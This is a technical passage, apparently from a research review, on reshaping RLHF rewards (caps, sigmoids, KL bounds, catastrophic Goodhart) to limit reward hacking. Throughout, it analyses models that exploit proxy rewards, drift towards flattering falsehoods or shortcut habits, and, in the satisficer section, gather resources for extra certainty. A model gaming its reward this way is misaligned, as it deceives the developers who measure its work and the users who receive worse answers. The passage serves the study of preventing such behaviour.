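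The benefit also depends on where the scores fall on the curve. Suppose the developer centres the reward on a reference response that scores 6. The exploit then has a centred score of 0, the excellent answer −4 and the poor answer −6. All three are on the convex half of the sigmoid, so attempting the exploit beats the excellent answer on average if it succeeds just over 3% of the time. The sigmoid discouraged the gamble in the earlier case, but here it encourages it far more than the raw scores did.

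Some nondecreasing curve gives gamble H a higher average than gamble G if and only if H is likelier than G to reach some threshold score. If there is such a threshold, a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 there makes H win. If there isn't, every nondecreasing curve gives G an average at least as high as H's, a result known as first-order stochastic dominance. An uncertain exploit is less likely than the excellent answer to reach a score of 2, so some of these curves rank it lower. An exploit that always works reaches every threshold that the excellent answer reaches, so no nondecreasing curve can make it lose.

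### Capping each outcome or capping the average

Developers normally apply a curve f to each score r and then average the results, so training maximises E[f(r)], where E stands for the average. Applying the curve to the average score instead, as f(E[r]), gives a different kind of agent. Stuart Armstrong discusses the difference in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, where a satisficer is an agent that is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, it can stop when it assigns a 90% probability to having built ten.

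A comment on the post compares the two versions, min(E[paperclips], 9) and E[min(paperclips, 9)], on a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The gamble averages ten paperclips, so it scores the full nine if the cap applies to the average. If the cap applies to each outcome instead, the gamble is worth almost nothing, far less than nine certain paperclips.

Capping the average also does little to restrain an agent. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong points out that if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, has a higher average than another, then it is at least as good after any nondecreasing function of that average. The policy with the highest average of all is therefore always permissible for a satisficer, however extreme it is. The satisficer has no reason to choose it over milder policies that also reach the target, and no reason to avoid it. (A KL penalty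 would break this tie in favour of whichever policy stays closest to the base model.)

Sometimes the satisficer has a reason to become a maximiser. Another comment on the earlier post describes a game-show contestant with a target of nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins she can take nine or turn them down for ten. A satisficer who won would accept the nine, so her average before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. By committing in advance to maximise, she raises it to 9. If the cap applied to each outcome instead of to the average, nine and ten would count the same, and committing would leave her average at 8.5.

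Armstrong considers replacing the increasing function with one that rewards only averages within a range, say between 4 and 6. This rules out simple maximising, but it still permits mixing an extreme policy with deliberate waste. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 averages 5, which is within the range.

An agent that caps the reward for each outcome has a different weakness. If every attempt either reaches the cap c or scores 0, the average reward is c times the probability of reaching the cap, so the agent maximises its average reward by maximising that probability. Armstrong's example is an agent with bounded utility that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has. With a cap of nine, raising the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.999% adds only about 0.009 to the average. If nothing else affects its reward, a maximiser still pursues this gain, and may gather resources or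 remove possible sources of interference to get it.

A small penalty for effort or side effects would stop the capped agent from pursuing the extra certainty, as long as the penalty exceeded 0.009. A penalty that small would not deter an uncapped agent that could always build another million paperclips. The cap makes other restraints more effective, but someone still has to add them.

Bounding the reward for each outcome reliably solves one problem, the St. Petersburg paradox. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the game pays 2ⁿ if this first happens on toss n. Each possible n adds 1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, and a maximiser would give up any finite amount to play. With a cap at 1,024, the average is only 11. Taking the logarithm of the payoff also makes this game's average finite, but the average becomes infinite again if the game pays exp(2ⁿ), because the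 logarithm has no upper bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that diminishing returns to money solve only the version with money prizes, and cites an argument that utility itself should be bounded. A bounded reward therefore protects against tiny chances of enormous scores, whether or not the scores are genuine.

### Reshaping the parts of a total

Reshaping can also change a choice that involves no randomness, if the developer reshapes the parts of a total before adding them. Suppose one plan earns 1 at each of three steps, and another earns 10 at the first step and nothing after. Their totals are 3 and 10, but a cap of 1 on each step changes them to 3 and 1. The cap reverses the order of the plans even though it never reverses the order of two single rewards.

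Atari video games provide the best-known example. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained the same kind of network on seven games, and during training replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This made it possible to use a single learning rate for all the games, even though their scores vary widely. Maximum scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to the range −1 to 1 for the same reason in their 2015 system, the deep Q-network (DQN). In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) calls the drawback an aliasing effect, because the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even if they come from very different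 situations in the game.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, examined what happens without the clip. They note that most nonzero rewards in these games lie outside the range −1 to 1, so a clipped agent learns to collect rewards often and not to maximise their sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns far fewer, but both count as 1 after clipping.

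Simply removing the reward clip made learning updates vary in size by more than six orders of magnitude across games. Pop-Art, which replaced the clip to solve this problem, shifts and rescales the numbers the network learns to predict, using running estimates of their mean and spread. It also adjusts the network's last layer at each rescaling so that predictions in the game's own units stay the same. Shifting and rescaling are affine, so Pop-Art can steady the updates without changing what counts as good play.

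In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but it scored more over a whole game. The paper's explanation is that both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead, so the agent with the accurate rewards chased a large immediate gain instead of following a safer strategy.

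Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4% in its favour, and the mean difference was 34%. (Pop-Art also replaced a second clip, on the errors in the network's predictions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reward clipping.) These results are a reason not to assume that a distorted reward must lead to worse performance. Clipping misrepresented the true objective, which was the game's own score, yet the clipped agent did better on 25 games. Its preference for frequent small rewards happened to suit many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that this is specific to Atari and doesn't carry over to other tasks.

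The same arithmetic applies when a developer scores a response on several qualities. Suppose response A scores 6 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and response B scores 2 for each. A's total is 5 and B's is 4, so no monotone transform of the total can put B ahead. But applying the sigmoid to each score before adding gives A 1.27 and B 1.76, which puts B ahead. The ranking can change because the sum of reshaped scores is not a monotone transform of the original sum. If A is truly the worse response, the change corrects a mis-ranking.

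This works only because the separate scores showed a problem that the total hid. If the worse response scores higher on both qualities, it still wins, whatever increasing curves the developer applies. The choice of curve also affects whether lopsided or balanced responses are favoured. Below its midpoint, the sigmoid favours lopsided responses, so scores of −4 and 0 beat two scores of −2. The log-sigmoid, which some developers apply to helpfulness and harmlessness scores before adding them, favours balance everywhere.

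### Which changes leave the best policy alone

Ng and his co-authors had described the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for a single environment with known probabilities. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function ψ of the state satisfies

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

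for every state s and action a, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Here s′ and γ have the same meaning as in potential-based shaping, and ψ works as the new measure of how much future reward each state offers. In other words, the rewards of inferior actions may change a great deal, provided that those actions stay inferior.

A cap can therefore be harmless in one environment and change the best policy in another. Suppose the choice is again between a sure score of 4 and a gamble that scores 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The gamble is better when p is above 40% with raw scores, but only when p is above 80% with a cap at 5. The cap makes no difference when p is 30% or 90%, but it changes the best choice when p is 60%. A developer who tests a cap in a simulator and finds that the best behaviour stays the same has learned little about whether it would stay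 the same in a setting with different odds.

Preserving the whole ranking of policies is harder than preserving only the best one, and it matters more in practice because training rarely reaches the optimum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, it can turn a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 10 or 0 into a certain reward of 5. A cap at 5, by contrast, lowers the 10 to 5 but leaves the 0 unchanged, so the average drops from 5 to 2.5.

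All of this assumes that the raw proxy is the correct standard and that a reshaping curve distorts it. That assumption is questionable for a reward model trained on human comparisons. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes. Noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind also reveal the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but only with unlimited data and only if human errors have exactly the form that the model assumes.

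The gap between two reward scores measures how reliably raters prefer one response to the other. A lead of 2 means that they prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and a lead of 4 means 98%. The larger lead is not necessarily worth twice as much, and raters would not necessarily accept a gamble that assumed it was. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures such gaps by asking people to choose between gambles, but RLHF data normally consists of choices between finished responses. The attitude to risk implied by the raw score therefore depends partly on how the reward model happened to be fitted, and a well-chosen reshaping curve might well improve on it.

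### Several candidates for the true reward

A concave curve is also useful when the true reward itself is uncertain. Suppose a system divides its effort between accuracy and friendliness, and there is a 60% chance that only accuracy matters and a 40% chance that only friendliness does. If x is the share spent on accuracy, the average reward is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1, so the system ignores friendliness. Taking the square root of each candidate reward changes the average to 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x) and lowers the best share for accuracy to 69%.

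The order of operations matters here, as it did for Armstrong's satisficers. Applying the square root after averaging the two candidates would leave the best choice at x = 1, because any increasing function of 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) is highest there. A developer with a single reward model has only one score to reshape, so reshaping it cannot produce this kind of compromise.

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong works through a larger case. People care about five known variables and 100 others from a set of 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising the variables, with diminishing returns on each. If its goal is the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, which raises each to about 14, and neglects everything else. If its goal is the average of all 105 variables that matter, it also spends something on the unknown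 ones, but almost nothing on a group of "stiff" variables that take 40 times as much of the budget to raise.

Armstrong then sets the goal to the lowest of the 105 variables, the most cautious way of combining them. Once there are about 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, and the agent has to raise all 1,005. He concludes that expected utility maximisation can avoid Goodhart failure if the utility function includes everything the designers know about their own uncertainty.

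The same approach can deal with the exploit in version 1. Suppose two candidate rewards agree on the honest answers, but one gives the exploit 6 and the other gives it −2. Let q be the probability that the second is correct. With raw scores, a maximiser prefers the excellent answer only if q is above 50%. With the sigmoid applied to each candidate, a q of just over 13% is enough. With a cap at 2, any doubt at all is enough, because the exploit can no longer score higher than the excellent answer. The sigmoid and the cap make a small suspicion count for much more, but they would do so equally if the suspicion were wrong and the high-scoring response really was excellent.

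Someone still has to supply the second candidate. Armstrong acknowledges that his example starts with a complete list of variables, each better when higher, and that a real agent might have neither the list nor the right direction for each variable. Commenters on his post add that raising one variable may lower another, and that the relationships between variables may change once optimisation begins. The candidates also need a common scale, since doubling all of one candidate's scores can change which compromise looks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preferences alone don't fix a unit for comparing one person's utilities with another's. If every candidate on the list scores the exploit above the excellent answer, no set of increasing curves will put the excellent answer first.

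## The case that a bounded reward limits drift from the base model

With a KL penalty, a bounded reward limits how far training can move a language model from its base model. This matters most for exploits that the base model almost never produces. The reward may still rank them too high, but training cannot make them common unless the bound is large compared with beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty.

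### How a bound on the reward limits the density ratio

Suppose every reshaped score f(r) lies between 0 and B. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the density ratio of a response y is

p(y) / p₀(y) = exp(f(r(y)) / beta) / Z

The numerator, exp(f(r)/beta), is at most exp(B/beta). Z is the base model's average of exp(f(r)/beta), and it is at least 1 because f(r) is never negative. So the ratio of a response's new probability to its probability under the base model is at most exp(B/beta). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most B/beta.

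The KL bound doesn't require perfect training. The base model has zero divergence from itself and an average reward of at least 0, so its penalised objective is at least 0. Any trained model that does no worse on this objective must have an average reward of at least beta × KL. Since the average reward cannot exceed B, the divergence cannot exceed B/beta. The limit on the density ratio is less robust to imperfect training, because a model might make one particular response far too likely without changing the average reward or the KL divergence much.

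A cap bounds the reward from above but not from below, so the argument is slightly different. The average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(m/beta), where m is the base model's average reshaped reward. With a ceiling at c, the density ratio is then at most exp((c − m)/beta) and the KL divergence is at most (c − m)/beta. This argument also covers the log-sigmoid, but not the logarithm.

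Developers usually worry about a family of exploits rather than one exact string. The odds that a response belongs to the family grow by a factor of at most exp(B/beta). With B/beta at 4, a family that makes up one in 1,000 of the base model's responses can reach at most 5.2%. To guarantee that it stays below 1%, B/beta must be about 2.3 or less. For a family that starts at one in a million, a B/beta of 9.2 is low enough to guarantee the same limit.

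### A penalty that grows as the curve flattens

The slope of the curve shows where this restraint comes from. Raising a response's score by a small amount d adds about f′(r) × d to its reshaped reward, where f′(r) is the slope of the curve at r, and so multiplies its odds by exp(f′(r) × d / beta). Raw rewards would give the same factor under a KL penalty of strength beta/f′(r). The curve therefore acts like a penalty whose strength depends on the score:

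| Score | Cap at 2 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | log(1 + r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | beta | 405 × beta | 1.0 × beta | undefined |
| 0 | beta | 4 × beta | 2 × beta | beta |
| 3 | infinite | 22 × beta | 21 × beta | 4 × beta |
| 6 | infinite | 405 × beta | 404 × beta | 7 × beta |

A cap leaves the penalty alone up to the ceiling and makes it infinite beyond. The sigmoid strengthens it at both ends.

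Version 1 of the running example shows how much this can matter. With beta at 0.5, the exact optimum gives these probabilities:

| Response | Base model | Raw rewards | Capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 60% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| Good answer | 30% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Excellent answer | 9.9% | 3.2% | 65.3% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Average true value | 0.50 | −1.83 | 1.56 |

Under the cap, the exploit becomes 6.6 times as likely as in the base model, and the KL divergence is 1.06. Both figures are well below the guaranteed upper bounds, which are a ratio of 55 and a divergence of 4 with B at 2, or 20 and 3 in the version for caps.

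An obvious objection is that the cap only does what a larger beta would do. The next table tests this by varying beta:

| Beta | Average true value, raw rewards | Average true value, capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | −1.83 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | −2.00 | 1.91 |

With raw rewards, the best result is about 0.76, at a beta near 1.4. At that beta, the penalty holds the exploit to 4.3% but leaves the poor answer at 35%, because a larger beta shrinks the effect of every gap in score by the same proportion. The cap removes the gap between the exploit and the excellent answer without changing the gaps among the honest answers.

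The advantage doesn't depend entirely on ties either. The sigmoid creates no ties, yet its average true value peaks at about 1.58, at a beta near 0.06. That average then falls towards −2 as beta shrinks further.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

The running example has only four responses, so its rewards have a maximum even before reshaping. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what can happen when rewards have no effective maximum. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

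The main theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite average. No matter how high the target for the average reward or how small the allowed KL divergence, some other distribution meets both conditions. A model can thus earn an extremely high average proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the base model.

The proof builds such a distribution. Pick a high threshold t, raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t for some constant c, and shrink the rest slightly to make room. Roughly c/t of the probability has moved up by t or more, so the average rises by about c or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence is about

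(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(score above t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t does, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10. With t at 1,000, the new model exceeds the threshold once in 100 responses, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t at a million, it exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with probability exp(−t), the same construction would give a divergence of about 10 at either threshold, so making the high rewards rarer and larger would not reduce the divergence.

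Kwa and colleagues then extend the theorem to language models. A model writes a response one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. They can therefore multiply the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward, and work out the next-token probabilities that produce exactly the reweighted distribution.

A second theorem shows that if the true value V is light-tailed under the base model, its average returns to a level no higher than the base model's as the KL divergence shrinks to zero. Together the two theorems give what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward is arbitrarily high and the true value is no better than the base model's. An earlier account of the same result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that the problem would be hard to spot, because the model behaves like the base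 model nearly all the time and gets an extreme proxy reward only a tiny fraction of the time.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The penalised objective has no maximum here, since Z is infinite for every beta. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might let true value grow as well.

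A bounded reward rules out the construction because a response that the model gives once in 100,000 times adds at most B/100,000 to the average reshaped reward, however high its raw score. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists a bounded reward as one of two remedies. The other is a direct limit on how much more likely any action can become. A bounded reward with a KL penalty also provides this limit, capping the increase at a factor of exp(B/beta).

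Bounding the reward has a drawback when extreme outcomes are genuine. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the profits, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Bounding the average brings the problem back

The bound must apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider the alternative of maximising

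σ(average of U) − beta × KL

This looks like a small change, but with heavy-tailed errors it makes matters worse than having no bound at all.

The first term cannot exceed 1. By the main theorem, a model can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 with almost no KL divergence, through a few enormous scores. A model with a divergence of k can achieve at most 1 − beta × k, so any model that differs noticeably from the base model does worse. Every near-optimal model is therefore nearly identical to the base model, and its true value is no better. Catastrophic Goodhart, which was one of several possible outcomes without the sigmoid, is the only near-optimal outcome with it.

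This is the difference between E[f(r)] and f(E[r]) that separated the two kinds of paperclip agent.

Holding the KL divergence near a fixed target, as some developers do by adjusting beta during training, doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average reward is large, the AI can raise it further without increasing the KL divergence by making its exploits more extreme and lowering the quality of its responses. They think the true value would probably end up close to the base model's.

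### Light tails, independence and selection

Light-tailed errors can be harmless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as beta falls towards 0. Because U = V + X, the factor exp(U/beta) in the exponential formula splits into exp(V/beta) × exp(X/beta). When the errors are independent of true value, the second factor averages to the same constant at every value of V, so the trained model has the same distribution of true value as one trained directly on V. (For very small beta, this also requires tails thinner than every exponential; otherwise Z is infinite.) In this case a cap would have little to protect against and might hold back improvement.

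The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. It clearly fails for the exploit in the running example, where an error of 8 comes with a true value of −2. Weakening the assumption even slightly breaks the result. Suppose the true value V is normal with variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise the error is zero. The error then averages zero at every level of true value and has light tails. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from a large true value, so nearly all the highest-scoring responses have a true value of 1 or less.

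Kwa and colleagues also analyse an optimiser with no KL penalty, which draws responses from the base model and keeps only those that score at least t. They again assume that the error X and the true value V are independent. If X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and its tail is clearly heavier than V's, average true value falls back to the base model's as t rises. If X's tail is thinner than every exponential and V has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit.

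Like best-of-n, this second optimiser uses only the order of the scores, so a sigmoid, which preserves that order, cannot limit its drift from the base model. A cap can limit the drift because all responses that reach it get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine the same kind of selection more closely. They measure the correlation between the proxy and the true value among the highest-scoring fraction of candidates, and ask what happens to it as that fraction shrinks. The errors are independent of the true value in all of these cases:

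| True value | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards 0 very slowly, and true value keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches 0, and true value levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and true value rises and then falls back to its average before selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation rises to 1 |

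El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the negative correlation for errors that follow a power law, meaning that their probability density falls as x⁻ᵏ, which gives a very heavy tail. A candidate with true value g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a high score m, and candidates that reach it overshoot by (m − g)/(k − 2) on average. Worse candidates need larger errors and so overshoot by more on average, which means that among candidates scoring above m, the worse ones tend to have higher scores.

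A strong overall correlation between the proxy and the true objective offers little protection against Goodhart failure. By a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, selecting more strictly than the top 49% is risky at a correlation of 0.9, and selecting more strictly than the top 14% is risky at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A cap on the proxy limits how strict selection can be. If 14% of candidates reach the cap, they all have the same score, so the proxy cannot be used to select a smaller group.

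The results get worse when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a heavier tail for worse outcomes. As selection gets stricter, average true value falls without limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, it only returns to the base model's level.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

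Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling only.

The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution and included an outlier, although one standard estimate of tail weight was consistent with light tails. The scores on Llama's text are a better guide to RLHF, because a real base model doesn't write random tokens.

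Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored only about 2.2, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that gave this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average reward only about 0.026 higher than Llama's. For the same divergence, a model could give only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise the average reward far more. This sequence therefore doesn't provide the large reward gain at low divergence that the theorem describes.

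The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out a better exploit. Still, the evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the usual reason for overoptimisation in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao's curves rise and then fall because errors and true value are dependent, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Heavy tails seem more likely where the reward comes from the outside world or a simulator. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives wealth and bugs in physics simulators as examples. Agents have used such bugs to produce values thousands of times larger than normal.

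### Unanimous preferences and infinite rewards

The way developers fit rewards can also make them extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that raters always prefer must have an infinitely higher score than its rival. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of beta, the coefficient on the KL penalty.

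Unanimity may be rare among raters as a whole, but it is common in small samples. If raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, three independent raters will all choose A 51% of the time. A perfect fit to those three labels would put A's reward infinitely far above B's.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns preferences into rewards. If q is the probability that raters prefer one response to another, ordinary RLHF in effect uses log(q/(1 − q)) as the reward. This curve is unbounded and becomes very steep near certainty, so raising q from 99% to 99.63% increases the reward as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. They propose a bounded curve instead, in particular q itself. The reward then lies between 0 and 1, so the density ratio cannot exceed exp(1/beta) even if the raters are unanimous.

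If two responses are equally common in the comparison data and raters always prefer the first, the first has an average q of 0.75 and the second has 0.25, counting a comparison of a response with itself as an even chance. At a beta of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e, about 2.7, rather than by infinity.

Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this drift than the theory suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise their reward models, which then underfit the data and give finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. The argument for a bound here differs from the one about exploits, because the proxy may well rank the two responses correctly and only exaggerate the gap between them.

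### Distance and direction

The guarantee limits how far the trained model can move from the base model, but the model may still move in the wrong direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of KL-penalised training on the average of any quantity g. For a reshaped reward, the change is

Cov(g, exp(f(r)/beta)) / Z

where the covariance is over the base model's responses. If g is true value, training lowers its average whenever this covariance is negative. A bound on f limits the size of the change but doesn't determine its sign.

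Suppose the base model gives an honest answer 90% of the time, with a true value of 1, and a flattering falsehood 10% of the time, with a true value of −1. The reward is 0 for the honest answer and 1 for the falsehood. If beta is 1, B/beta is only 1, but training still raises the share of falsehoods to 23% and lowers the average true value from 0.80 to 0.54. The KL divergence is only 0.07, so a developer who monitored nothing else would see no cause for alarm.

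The guarantee protects against rare failures much better than against common ones. A B/beta of 4 holds a one-in-1,000 exploit to 5.2%, but it would allow a falsehood that starts at 10% to reach 86%. A much smaller B/beta would restrain both, but it would also make training nearly pointless. At 0.1, the probability of any group of responses can change by at most 2.5 percentage points. If true values span a range of 4, as in the running example, the average true value can then change by at most 0.1.

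The guarantee puts almost no limit on drift when B/beta is large. If the reward is between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, then B/beta is 1,000. The limit on the density ratio is then e¹⁰⁰⁰, which would let almost any response dominate.

Some training procedures also loosen the limit by periodically resetting the base model in the KL penalty to the latest trained model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, k rounds of this have the same effect as dividing beta by k. The limit on the KL divergence from the original model therefore grows to k × B/beta. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower beta led to similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward.

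Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, even with bounded rewards. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, so it is only slightly larger for a very large ratio than for a large one. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself and limits it to roughly 1 + B/beta. When B/beta is 10, the ratio could reach about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone, but only about 11 with both penalties.

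A cap may still work even where the guarantee is too loose to explain why. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested caps on a method that adds a reward to each candidate token's log-probability during generation, without changing the model's weights. They used Qwen3-8B and raised the reward strength, 1/beta, from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared 300 of the responses with the unmodified model's. Without a cap, the average reward rose with the reward strength, but the share of comparisons that the method won or tied fell below 40%. At the higher strengths, capping each token's reward at 2 or 5 gave lower average rewards but better results in GPT-4's comparisons. With the cap at 2, Wang and colleagues saw no reward hacking at any strength they tried.

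They attribute this to a bound on the KL divergence. When rewards are applied at every token, the bound is T × B/beta, where T is the number of tokens and B is the cap. For a response of 100 tokens, with a cap of 2 and a reward strength (1/beta) of 2, the bound is 400, which is so loose that some other effect of the cap probably accounts for most of the improvement.

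## Are the errors confined to very high scores?

A flattening curve changes high scores most, so it helps most when the proxy's errors are at the top of the scale. That is the case in version 1 of the running example, where the exploit outscores every honest answer. In version 2, the flattering falsehood scores only 1.5, so any cap low enough to affect it also affects the excellent answer. Much of the disagreement about saturating rewards is about which version real reward models resemble.

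### The log-sigmoid of the centred reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, made the strongest early case for saturation. They started from the goal of training, and their derivation doesn't assume that high scores are suspicious. Suppose each response either is or isn't "good", and the developer wants the responses that the base model would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of those responses is

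p(y) = p₀(y) × P(good | y) / Z

Raising P(good | y) to the power 1/beta makes the strength of this reweighting adjustable. KL-penalised training multiplies p₀(y) by exp(f(r(y)) / beta), which equals P(good | y)^(1/beta) when f(r(y)) = log P(good | y).

That leaves the definition of "good". Wang and colleagues count a response as good if raters would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score, so the curve is

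f(r) = log σ(r − r_ref)

The reshaped reward is the log-sigmoid of the centred reward. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and beta at 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 999/99, or about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart. Among poor responses, the log-sigmoid changes almost nothing. With either reward, training multiplies the odds of a response with a 1% chance of beating the reference over one with a 0.1% chance by about 10.

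They tested the curve on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, with about 40,000 human comparisons for each quality. The reward models had 220 million parameters, which was small even for 2024. The language model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and they trained it with PPO at a range of penalty strengths. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the base model's responses to the prompt.

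Two judges that were not used in training compared the trained models' responses with the base model's. One was a larger reward model, and the other was a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better response. Under both judges, training on the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than training on raw rewards at every level of KL divergence.

Models should be compared at equal divergence because a flatter reward also makes a model drift less at any given beta. Wang and colleagues had to use a weaker penalty with the log-sigmoid to reach the same divergence, so its advantage doesn't come just from staying closer to the base model. At roughly equal divergence, the log-sigmoid models also gave fewer responses with very low proxy rewards and fewer with very high ones. The drop in low scores suggests that training improved responses to prompts that had been neglected under the raw reward. The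 drop in high scores is weaker evidence of less reward hacking, since any curve that flattens at the top reduces the incentive to reach very high scores, whether or not the responses deserve them.

They therefore also measured two shortcuts. Models trained for helpfulness tended to format their answers as lists, and models trained for harmlessness tended to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist, lawyer or other professional. The models trained on raw rewards exploited both habits much more than those trained on the log-sigmoid. Both habits are ordinary features of responses rather than rare strings of tokens with enormous scores, so the result suggests that the log-sigmoid can restrain common flaws too, at least when those flaws add points to responses that already beat the reference.

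The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the small ones, so it may share their errors, including a bias towards lists. The PaLM 2 judge is more independent, but it is still a model used in place of human judges.

An ablation on the helpfulness task shows how much the position of the curve's bend matters. Centring alone made no difference, as the theory predicts. The log-sigmoid alone, with the bend fixed at a raw score of 0 for every prompt, did worse than raw rewards. Each prompt's zero point is arbitrary, so a fixed bend can leave all of a prompt's responses on the flat part of the curve, where the model learns almost nothing from them, or all on the nearly straight part, which offers no protection.

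### Adding two transformed rewards

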